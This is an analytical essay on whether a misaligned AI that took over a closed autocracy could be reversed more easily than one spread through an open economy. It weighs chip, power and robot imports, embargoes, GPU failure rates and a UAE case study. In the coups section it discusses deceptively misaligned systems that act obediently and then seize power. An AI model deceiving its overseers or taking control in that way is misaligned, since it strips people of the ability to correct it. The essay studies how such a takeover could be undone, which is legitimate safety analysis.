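# Would a misaligned AI in control of a closed autocracy be easier to reverse than one spread across an open economy?

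## What is the claim, and what is it a reply to?

In an AI takeover, an AI system gains control that the people subject to it can no longer withdraw by ordinary means, such as dismissing an official, voting out a government or switching off a machine. Most discussion concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. No takeover of this kind has happened, and researchers disagree about how likely one is. Some who take the possibility seriously have asked which countries such a system could capture most easily. The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known of those who say dictatorships are the most vulnerable.

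One possible reply is that the kind of regime an AI could capture most easily may also be the kind people could most easily win back. An AI that came to rule a closed autocracy would still need the state's imports, such as processors, spare parts, fuel and machine tools. If other countries stopped selling them, its hold might weaken, and people might regain control of the country. An open economy has many independent firms, owners and public bodies that trade freely with other countries, so an AI whose influence ran through thousands of them would have no single supply line for anyone to cut.

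### How an AI could come to run a dictatorship

Governing has always taken many people, and they can refuse to cooperate. Officials can resign rather than carry out an order, soldiers can decline to join a coup, and employees can leak information. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, treat this as a check even on dictators, who need soldiers, civil servants and workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence to AI, likewise observes that totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus.

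Advanced AI could remove that check. Davidson and colleagues assume systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. To estimate how many human-equivalent workers one company could run, the report divides a forecast of the largest AI company's computing power in 2030, about 10^23 operations per second, by estimates of the human brain's, which range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI by then uses each operation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion such workers around the clock. The case for robots is weaker. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could drop below $1 as production grows, but they concede that robots need significant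 technical progress before they match people at every task.

The steps described in the report can be combined into a sequence for an autocracy. A ruler who distrusts his ministries installs AI systems to read reports and draft decrees, then to watch and censor the population. This alone makes the state much stronger, even before any machine carries a weapon. AI then takes over police work. The army probably comes last, because militaries are cautious about autonomous weapons, though a war scare or a rival's build-up could speed up deployment. Each replacement looks like a gain to the ruler, because a system trained to obey him replaces a person whose loyalty he had to earn. Eventually a general strike achieves little, because machines do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler can discard even the supporters who helped him. The country is now an automated autocracy, a state without effective checks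 on its ruler in which AI systems do most of the administration, policing and military work.

Davidson and colleagues wrote mainly about coups and designed their safeguards for democracies. But they think the danger exists under any political system, and that a sitting autocrat could use the same techniques to consolidate power.

So far the AI systems have been obedient. The report gives only a few lines to the possibility that they have goals of their own and take over. People who don't know their AI is misaligned might stage a coup with "deceptively misaligned" systems, which behave obediently while holding other aims. The coup might succeed for a time, until the systems seized power themselves. This scenario depends on the ruler failing to detect the misalignment. Open misalignment would be less dangerous in this respect, since few rulers would hand an army to software that visibly disobeyed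 them.

A reader's comment under *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report on the forum LessWrong, explains why the last step might be easy. Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI and can't readily use other people to keep it in check. The comment also supports the other side, because it argues that if the systems hand power back to the person who gave the orders, that is some evidence that their alignment works. If they don't, the ruler loses power and his subjects gain nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what control consists of, makes the general point that control is not always zero-sum and that several parties can lose it at once.

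### Harari's argument

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, Harari describes dictatorship and democracy as two ways of moving information. In a dictatorship, all information flows to one hub, where one person decides. Companies, associations and individuals in a democracy make most decisions without asking permission, so much of the information never passes through the capital. Democracies also have what he calls self-correcting mechanisms, such as elections, courts and free media, which can identify and undo mistakes at the centre.

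Harari infers from this that a powerful AI would threaten dictators in a way they would recognise, because their worst fear is a subordinate who becomes too powerful to control. No Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, he says, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. The AI would not need to defeat the state, because where one person holds all the power, "whoever controls that person controls the empire". Autocrats also tend to be paranoid, which Harari thinks makes them easy to manipulate.

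Harari explains the democratic half of the comparison most plainly in another interview, SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. He says an AI that had learned to manipulate an American president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, the state governors, the press, large corporations and campaigning groups. In his book *Nexus* (2024), he calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", a line that SuperSummary's study guide quotes from page 359. According to the guide, he means it as a warning, not a prediction.

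*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a paper on AI and law, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Strong states depend on loyalty, honour, sacrifice and the fear of punishment, and an AI agent lacks the psychology that makes any of these work. The paper argues that authoritarian governments will therefore be unable to reliably align such systems or sanction them, and would face redundant and disaffected citizens at the same time.

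The argument rests on an analogy between software and eunuchs, governors and generals, and nobody has tested it on a closer case. The analogy supports the narrow point that one gatekeeper is easier to get past than many. It is a weaker guide to how many gatekeepers an open society has. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A legislature, a court and a newspaper that all consult the same model are not fully independent obstacles.

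Harari also makes an argument about correction that counts against the reply. He argues that an AI at the hub of a centralised system would still make terrible mistakes, and that the system would have no mechanism to correct them. He is responding to people who expect AI to rescue central planning because it can process information that overwhelmed Soviet officials. If he is right, the kind of state that is easiest to capture is also the least likely to correct itself, so the case that an automated autocracy is easier to reverse has to rely on correction from outside its borders.

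### The reply in five steps

Set out in full, the contrary claim is a chain.

1. The state needs inputs it cannot make. The obvious ones are AI chips, the processors (mainly GPUs) built for training and running large AI models. They supply its compute, the total processing capacity available for that work. Some inputs may be a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops the whole system.
2. Outsiders can withhold those inputs. Such a cut-off is a deliberate refusal of goods, energy or services, and it requires the suppliers to act together and to keep smugglers out.
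3. Capacity then falls before substitutes arrive. Chips fail permanently at some attrition rate, the share of working chips lost each year, and without replacements the stock shrinks. Against this runs the AI's progress towards self-sufficiency, the point at which it and its machines can maintain and expand themselves with no human labour.
4. People can retake control of the weakened state. They might be its own inhabitants, a foreign army, or both.
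5. Dispersed control lacks this weakness. An AI that acts through many firms, services and institutions at once, with no single centre, has no border around it and no short list of imports to stop. It may still be open to common-cause failure, in which many separate units fail together because they share an input or a flaw.

No one appears to have published this argument in full, and neither Harari nor Davidson and colleagues make it, but parts of it exist. *AI-Enabled Coups* says in a note that if the leaders of a coup control only one state, outside actors could stop them from making their rule permanent, but that treaties of non-interference might themselves become permanent. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a regime trying to lock itself in would have to overcome serious technical challenges and resistance from its citizens and the rest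 of the world. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that no single institution makes all the world's important decisions, so it may be a long way from seizing one government to controlling everything. All three passages are about human rulers, and none compares an autocracy with an open economy.

The first two steps at least resemble things that already happen. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and almost every other state gets access through programming interfaces and cloud services. One export directive took effect within days, faster than any buyer could arrange a replacement. This is good evidence that states depend on foreign suppliers and that a supplier can act quickly,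 but it is weaker evidence for the claim itself. A supplier can shut off a remote service, but chips already installed in a domestic data centre keep working after shipments end. China, an autocracy, is also one of the two producers, so dependence is mildest in one of the few states that could build an automated autocracy without foreign models.

### What would count as undoing a takeover

Describing a captured regime as "collapsing" conflates three outcomes that can occur separately. Degradation is a gradual loss of capacity because worn or broken parts go unreplaced. Isolation means that outsiders have cut off the state's trade and network connections, so the AI cannot easily extend its reach abroad. Reversal means that people regain lasting control.

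Suppose an embargo puts half the data centres of an automated autocracy out of use. The AI might drop its research projects and economic planning and use the remaining capacity to run surveillance and armed drones. This would be severe degradation without reversal, and the population could be worse off than before, since an AI with misaligned goals has no reason to favour them when it rations what is left. Isolation can also fully protect everyone outside without changing anything for the people inside. Reversal might need neither degradation nor isolation, since engineers who found a working shutdown command in the first week would end the AI's control before any chips wore out. Reversal must also last, so people who retake the capital achieve very little if they keep running the ministries on copies of the same model.

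The first three steps of the chain lead to degradation, and a well-enforced cut-off also brings isolation. Only the fourth step leads to reversal, and we can learn least about that step from studying chips and supply chains.

### Easy to capture and easy to reverse

The reply can hold even if Harari is right, because an AI that takes control easily may also be easy to remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes to catastrophe, makes the same distinction about concentrated power in general. It argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment; one must also explain why the available means of correction fail. The paper also does not assume that wide diffusion is safe.

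The two quantities combine in a simple formula:

P(permanent loss) = P(capture) × (1 − P(reversal after capture))

As an invented example, suppose a misaligned AI has a 10% chance of capturing a closed autocracy, and a 50% chance of being reversed if it does. Suppose it has a 4% chance of capturing an open economy, but only a 10% chance of being reversed afterwards.

| Case | Capture | Reversal after capture | Permanent loss |
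|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Open economy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Closed autocracy at break-even | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.036 |

An AI takeover is five times as likely to be reversed in the autocracy, but the autocracy is still the worse risk because it is two and a half times as likely to be captured. The two risks are equal only if the autocracy's chance of reversal rises to 0.64. So the reply can be right about reversal, and autocracies may still be the more dangerous place for a misaligned AI to emerge.

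The chance of reversal at which the autocracy breaks even with the open economy depends heavily on how strong Harari's argument is. If the open economy's figures stay the same and the autocracy's chance of capture is 5%, only slightly above the open economy's 4%, the autocracy breaks even at a 28% chance of reversal. If its chance of capture is 20%, it breaks even at 82%. Lowering the open economy's chance of reversal to zero changes the result surprisingly little, since the original autocracy would still need a 60% chance of reversal to break even.

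The formula accounts for the chance of a loss but not its size. An AI spread through a large trading economy might bring down many countries, while one confined to a single state might not. The formula also treats the cases as independent, but an AI that captured an autocracy could use it as a base for attacks on its neighbours and so raise everyone else's risk.

It does give a sense of how likely the five steps have to be. If the cut-off is the only route back, the chance of reversal is the product of the probabilities of the first four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. For the product to reach 0.64, those probabilities must average nearly 0.9. If each is 0.8, which most people would call likely, the product is about 0.41.

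## What would a machine-run state have to import?

The reply to Harari assumes that an automated autocracy would need goods it cannot make. Every country does to some degree, including the United States, so it matters how many suppliers each good has and how long the state could manage without it.

The AI would run in data centres, which contain processors, memory, networking equipment, cooling systems and backup power (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). The AI would also need a grid to supply the data centres, fuel for the power stations, and robots and drones to do physical work.

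### AI chips

Making an AI chip involves several companies. Engineers lay out its circuits with specialised design software, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, an undated industry guide, lists two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, among the dominant firms at this stage. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

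Fabrication is almost as concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The processor also needs memory that can supply data as fast as it can use it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips. Packaging then joins the memory and the processor into a single unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as critical components, and it counts TSMC's output for the first two.

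A state that bought its own factory tools would still depend on the companies that made them. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and the maker's engineers do much of the work. PauseAI's *AI Chip Supply Chain* adds that EUV machines have a remote kill switch, but PauseAI is a campaign group and a weak authority on this. An AI that knew about the switch would try to disconnect the machines from outside networks. A lack of engineers and parts would be harder to get around but slower to take effect.

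Most of this chain matters only to a state that makes chips. A country that imports finished processors doesn't need design software or lithography machines, but it does need a seller. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, while Google and Amazon supply much of the rest and Huawei has a small but growing share. TSMC makes nearly all the American designs, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD still depends on the same manufacturer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes more generally how a company far up the chain affects every organisation below it, including those it never deals with, so trouble at one point can spread through the whole system.

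Huawei is the main exception, because it sells AI chips that the United States does not license. It would be a natural supplier for an autocracy that Washington had cut off, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out that Huawei's output depends partly on foreign memory chips.

An embargo on chips would leave the AI in a captured state with its existing software and data, but with a fixed stock of machines to run on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control chips better than the other ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.

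### Power, cooling and robots

The rest of the equipment comes from more companies in more countries. Three firms, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, build most of the world's large gas turbines, but a state without these turbines could use smaller engines, older plants or solar panels. Transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level a data centre can use, come from manufacturers in Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Chillers, pumps and heat exchangers have even more makers, and a data centre short of cooling can run its chips more slowly.

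The difficulty with this equipment is usually delay. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives lead times of years for power and cooling infrastructure, and Marciniak notes that a country can have plenty of electricity while one region lacks the substations and lines to deliver it. In west London, some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a grid connection. Some of the delay in building power lines comes from permits and land purchases, which a government without effective checks can ignore. An automated autocracy would therefore probably move faster, but it would still have to wait for transformers.

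Much network equipment depends on Taiwanese manufacturing, as the processors do. Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Huawei are among the main suppliers of the switches that let thousands of processors work as one machine, and TSMC makes most of the advanced chips inside the American products. An embargo on Taiwanese chips would therefore affect both the processors and the network.

Robots and drones depend on a different country, China, which makes most of the world's small drones and the motors, batteries and rare-earth magnets that go into them. China also installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That figure measures use rather than the manufacture of parts, but it suggests that the largest customers for those parts are in China. The United States and its allies could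 stop most advanced chips from reaching an autocracy with almost no effect on its supply of drones, so they would need China's help to cut off both.

Fuel has the most sellers of any import, and its importance varies most from state to state. Cuba depends on imported oil to run its power stations, while several of the richest autocracies export oil.

### How soon the state would feel each loss

The loss of some imports would affect a state at once. A foreign cloud service can stop within hours, and a power station with no stored fuel stops almost as quickly. Within months, the state would run short of consumables such as filters, coolant, pump seals, storage drives, drone batteries and propellers. If it had chip factories, they would also run short of specialised gases and chemicals. Chips and transformers would last for years.

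These are rough estimates, and stockpiles would change them. A government with ninety days of diesel could withstand a fuel embargo for about that long, and one that expects an embargo can buy more. The estimate for the last group also doesn't separate how long a part lasts from how long it takes to replace. A large transformer can run for decades, so the state might not notice that it could no longer buy one. If a transformer failed or was bombed, part of a data centre could lose power until a replacement arrived, and under an embargo none might come.

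Some new chips replace broken ones and keep the system running, while others help it keep up with foreign systems. A cut-off would affect these two uses differently. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued for three years, the rest of the world would be adding capacity at more than fifteen times the present rate while the captured state added none. The state would become much weaker relative to a foreign army or a foreign AI, but its hold over its own population might not change, because the population would have no new chips either.

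### Four kinds of state

*A state that rents its AI* would lose the most, and soonest, if foreign supplies were cut off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from the others, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that companies using the models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, some in the middle of a task. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. A government that had replaced its civil servants with such a service would have had no administration for almost three weeks, unless another provider was willing to step in.

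If the state rents its AI from a foreign provider, the misaligned AI runs in the provider's data centres rather than in the captured country, and copies of it may be working for banks and hospitals in the provider's economy. Outsiders who still controlled the provider could free the captured country in an afternoon, but they would still have to deal with a misaligned AI at home.

*A state that hosts imported chips* could seize them from their foreign owners. It would lose remote support at once and spare parts within months, but the chips would keep working until they failed. The reply seems designed for this situation.

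*A state with an outdated chip industry*, such as Russia, imports its advanced processors but can make simpler chips at home. Those are good enough for radios, power controllers and many weapons, so an embargo would do less damage to its police and army than to its large AI models. But its chip factories depend on imported tools, materials and spare parts, which a state without factories doesn't need.

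*A state that is rebuilding the whole semiconductor supply chain* wants domestic suppliers at every stage. China is the only autocracy close to having them, but it still lacks some. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

| State | Lost at once | Lost within months | Lost within years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents foreign AI | The AI itself | Little, because it owns little hardware | Little |
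| Hosts imported chips | Remote support and foreign software services | Cooling parts, storage drives, drone batteries | AI chips, transformers |
| Has an outdated chip industry | Foreign software services | The same parts, plus factory materials | AI chips, factory tools |
| Is rebuilding the whole chain | Little | Materials it cannot yet make | Whatever tools and memory it still imports |

Any of the four would also lose fuel at once if it imported fuel and had no stocks.

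Countries can move between these groups, and many are trying to. By mid-2026, 67 countries and the European Union were backing "sovereign AI" projects, meant to give them their own computing power, models or data, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). Forty per cent of the countries it tracks had only one such project. *Sovereign by necessity?* uses an earlier edition of the CNAS index and reports that foreign companies are partners in about 70% of the projects, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud services usually fills it with American chips, so it moves from renting to hosting but still depends on American suppliers.

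### The United Arab Emirates as a host

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, has some of the most ambitious AI plans outside the United States and China. Nothing suggests that a misaligned AI is in charge there, but the country shows what a state has to buy to host AI.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of one gigawatt. G42, Abu Dhabi's flagship AI company, is building that phase, called Stargate UAE, with the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts were almost finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and everything after the first gigawatt was still only planned.

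Even 200 megawatts could power enough computing for a great deal of administration. *Sovereign by necessity?* says a cluster of 100,000 processors needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so the finished part could power roughly 110,000 to 150,000 of them. If each processor performs about 10^15 operations a second, as an Nvidia H100 does, the method Davidson and colleagues applied to the largest AI company gives between one thousand and fifteen million human-equivalent workers. The low estimate is enough to staff a single ministry, while the high one exceeds the country's population of about eleven million.

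In July 2026, Washington allowed the Emirati company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they must either have become American companies or go through a separate approval process. The US government has not explained what becoming American would involve. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, have licence-free status for their own UAE projects. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), almost all of this access depends on Nvidia, and AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same US approvals. The UAE therefore cannot avoid US approval by switching between these sellers.

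Foreigners also supply much of the software and operate some of the data centres. On 2 November 2026, the state oil company ADNOC announced that it would use OpenAI's systems to coordinate oil production and trading, while Abu Dhabi investment bodies signed agreements that include AI for public administration. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that human specialists will still control important decisions at ADNOC. The UAE therefore rents foreign AI systems while hosting data centres at home, and an American order like the one in June could restrict its access to that software long before its chips wore out.

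Electricity is the UAE's great advantage. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres took about 3, or 2%, according to consultancy figures in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). One gigawatt of data centre capacity running all year would use almost three times as much as all the country's data centres did in 2025, and the full campus would use a quarter of the national total. To meet this demand, the government is building new generating capacity, including a $6.1 billion project that combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to deliver one gigawatt around the clock, and a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. An embargo could not cut off sunlight, and the country has large gas reserves, though it has long bought additional gas from Qatar by pipeline. An embargo could block new panels, batteries and turbines,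 but those already installed can run for years.

Data centres are also vulnerable in war. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain (Soliman, 2026, *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*). Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data and resources held in only one of its UAE zones. The UAE now plans to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, citing Reuters). Each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and The National notes that splitting a cluster can make it slower at training large models. The new plan makes the system harder to destroy, but it also means the country must import more equipment.

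### What "closed" can mean

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which counted large clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* is the source of the 90% figure quoted earlier for the two countries together. Because the methods differ, the safest estimate for the rest of the world is between a tenth and a fifth.

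The rest of the world includes Europe, Japan, India and many other democracies, so autocracies other than China have only part of that share. They also don't own all the compute they host. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of their chips are in other countries.

An autocracy with closed politics can still be open to trade. Harari's argument about capture concerns politics, while the argument about imports concerns trade. The UAE has closed politics and one of the most open economies in the world, whereas North Korea is closed in both respects. North Korea has far fewer foreign supplies to lose, but for the same reason it could hardly have built a large AI system. *Sovereign by necessity?* finds that only the United States and China are credibly on course for independent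 frontier AI, and that even they rely on foreign lithography and Taiwanese factories. Any other autocracy with a large AI system must have traded heavily while building it. If it then closed its borders, it would have to rely on what it had already bought.

A state would need to import much less to run a small system. Several developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a state could set up domestic computers to run such models for sensitive government work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which even a poor dictatorship might be able to afford. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls on compute may miss specialised military systems that need very little of it. A regime that used AI mainly to censor messages, recognise faces and fly drones might need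 only a few thousand chips, and outsiders would find a shipment of that size much harder to stop than the equipment for a 200-megawatt data centre.

The claim therefore holds well for rich autocracies that host large amounts of foreign hardware, especially the Gulf monarchies. It holds even better for a state that rents its AI, as long as the misaligned system has not also taken over the supplier. It holds partly for Russia, where losing imports would degrade large models more than weapons, and rather badly for a poor regime with a few thousand chips. It is weakest for China, the autocracy most able to replace its foreign suppliers.

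## How fast would its computers fail without replacements?

Under an embargo, a state would keep the imported chips it already hosted, but that stock could only shrink. Published figures for the attrition rate range from under 1% to about 30% a year, largely because they count different things. The better evidence points to a few per cent a year during a chip's first five or six years. There is very little evidence about older chips.

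### Errors, interruptions and dead chips

Operators log every fault that disrupts their work, but restarting the machine clears most of them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta has 848 Nvidia GPUs of the Ampere generation (A100s and the smaller A40s) and 320 newer H100s. The Ampere GPUs logged 63,253 errors, one for every 67 hours that a node (a server with several GPUs) was running. But one defective GPU produced nearly all the errors of the most common type. A node typically came back after about 18 minutes, and nodes were available 99.5% of the time.

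Very few of the GPUs seem to have failed permanently. Six of the 848 had serious memory errors and four had memory faults that the built-in repair mechanism could not fix, and Cui and colleagues think the staff probably replaced them. That is 0.3% to 0.5% of GPUs a year, depending on whether the two groups overlap. The true rate must be somewhat higher, since other faults can also destroy a GPU. If all 31 cases in which a GPU lost contact with its server had been permanent too, the rate would be about 2%. Delta's users also didn't work the GPUs very hard, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 40% for the A40s. We can't conclude much from the H100 records, because those GPUs had only just arrived and were mostly idle.

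IBM's figure looks much worse, with 2–5% of nodes suffering a hardware failure each month. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper on keeping AI models running through hardware faults, cites this rate. It comes from IBM's experience with Vela, an AI supercomputer that the company switched on in 2022 and roughly doubled in size a year later, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). At that rate, every hundred nodes would have 24 to 60 failures a year.

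But those are failures of nodes, and a Vela node contains eight GPUs as well as ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. Even if every failure had destroyed exactly one GPU, IBM would have lost 3% to 7.5% of its GPUs a year. Node failures may still matter more to a captured state than to IBM, which can send a broken server back to its manufacturer. Under an embargo, the state could permanently lose a server to a fault that IBM would have fixed in a few days, unless its own technicians could repair it.

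The most widely quoted rate, 9% a year, comes from Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for the website Tom's Hardware. Shilov starts from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times. Faulty GPUs and the links between them caused 148 of the interruptions, and faulty GPU memory caused 72. Scaling those up to a year gives

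(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

The 9% figure treats every interruption as a dead GPU. In a training run, thousands of GPUs work in step, so a brief fault in one can halt them all, and that GPU may work again after a reset. In the Delta logs, 4,322 jobs failed within twenty seconds of a GPU error, while the memory faults that probably led to replacements affected at most ten GPUs. Many of those errors came from users' own software, so the ratio would not carry over to Meta. Still, 9% is better read as a ceiling for those 54 days than as an estimate of permanent losses.

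GPUs could exceed this failure rate as they age, and Shilov expects them to fail more often after their first year. But new hardware often has a burst of early failures from defective units, and most of Delta's serious memory errors occurred while staff were still testing the machine. Fifty-four days is too short to show which effect is larger.

### Seven years of Titan

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019, offers a much longer record. The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World’s Largest GPU Supercomputer* puts utilisation at 90% or more. The main study of Titan's failures, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 GPU-years, where one GPU-year is one GPU installed for one year.

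Later writers have drawn opposite conclusions from this study. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average time to failure of about 2.8 years from it and derives an attrition rate of about 30% a year. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads one of the study's charts as showing that over 95% of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled cages were still working after three years.

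The average life of all Titan's GPUs must have been longer than 2.8 years. An average of 2.8 years would have produced about 36,000 failures over 100,000 GPU-years, but the data include only a little over 30,000 GPUs, most of which never failed. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper, reanalyses the records of the 19,319 GPUs left after data cleaning. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed, and the others were still working when the record stopped or when staff removed them.

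The 2.8-year figure is most likely the average age of only the GPUs that failed, or else it counts healthy GPUs as dead on the day somebody removed them. Either would make lifetimes look far too short. Suppose ten GPUs start work together. Two fail, at an average age of 2.8 years, and the other eight are still running when the study ends after six years. Together, the ten have run for 53.6 years with two failures, which is one failure per 27 years of operation, or about 4% a year.

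Titan's own average is close to that. It had 4,220 failures in 100,000 GPU-years, or about 4% a year, though this figure is rough because the cleaned data leave out many GPUs. A more pessimistic estimate would include every GPU removed for any reason. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 slots, so at least 11,000 were replacements, or about 11% a year.

Goedecke's figure is sound for the GPUs he chose, but those had the best survival rates. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom and warmed as it rose, and *SSH-Net* finds lower survival in the top cages. Even within the bottom cage, Goedecke reads survival after six years as above 90% for the lowest GPUs and only a little over 60% for the highest. Although these GPUs were in the same machine and did the same work, the lowest failed at less than 2% a year and the highest at more than 8%.

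The averages also hide a change in 2016, when GPUs began to fail in an unexpected way. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the study reports that silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on the circuit boards. All the boards had the same resistor, so this was a common-cause failure. By early 2017 the laboratory had replaced roughly 8,500 of the GPUs, most of them before they failed. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues explain in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that it could not replace the rest because Nvidia no longer made the part.

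The older half of Titan went through something like an embargo. Nvidia advised the laboratory on which GPUs were most likely to fail, which helped it decide where to use the replacements it had. The laboratory later favoured the more reliable GPUs for its largest jobs, and Titan kept working until 2019. An embargoed state would have neither the 8,500 new GPUs nor Nvidia's advice, and without them Titan's losses would surely have been higher than 4%.

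### Where "three years at most" comes from

Articles about AI spending often claim that a data-centre GPU lasts one to three years. Goedecke traced the claim to Shilov's article, which took it from a social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. The post quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company, who thought a GPU under constant heavy use would last three years at most. Goedecke suspects the quotation comes from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions, which rewards them for sounding certain. Shilov warned readers that he could not verify the architect's identity, but the claim has spread without that warning. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* uses a three-year life to calculate that one large data centre could go through 300,000 GPUs in the time a gamer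 uses up one.

Several operators have kept chips for much longer. The French supercomputer Jean Zay runs its GPUs 85–94% of the time for five to six years, then moves them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). At an attrition rate of 30% a year, only about a sixth would be left after six years, too few to justify moving them. Google has said it still runs eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full utilisation. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The Google and Amazon statements are weaker evidence than Jean Zay, because a company can truthfully say it still uses old chips without saying how many have failed.

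Part of the confusion comes from a separate argument about money, which is that a working chip may not be worth running when a newer one does more work with the same electricity. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a commentary by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, says a chip stays competitive for the most demanding work for only one or two years. Renting an H100 once cost more than $8 an hour, but by December 2025 it cost about $2.10. Kshirsagar cites an index in which Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are about 25 times more efficient, so a data centre with a limited power supply might do better to throw its H100s away.

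Some in the industry disagree. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that analysts at Alpine Macro think older chips remain useful for running models, rather than training them, and that using more chips can make up for lower quality.

An embargoed state could mostly ignore this dispute. It cannot buy Blackwell chips, so an old H100 is worth running as long as its work is worth the electricity, and scarcity would make each surviving chip more valuable. The short commercial life matters only if the state is also short of electricity, because its old chips would do much less computing per megawatt than its rivals' newer ones.

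### How a fixed stock shrinks

If a constant share of the working chips fails each year, the stock follows the same curve as radioactive decay:

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

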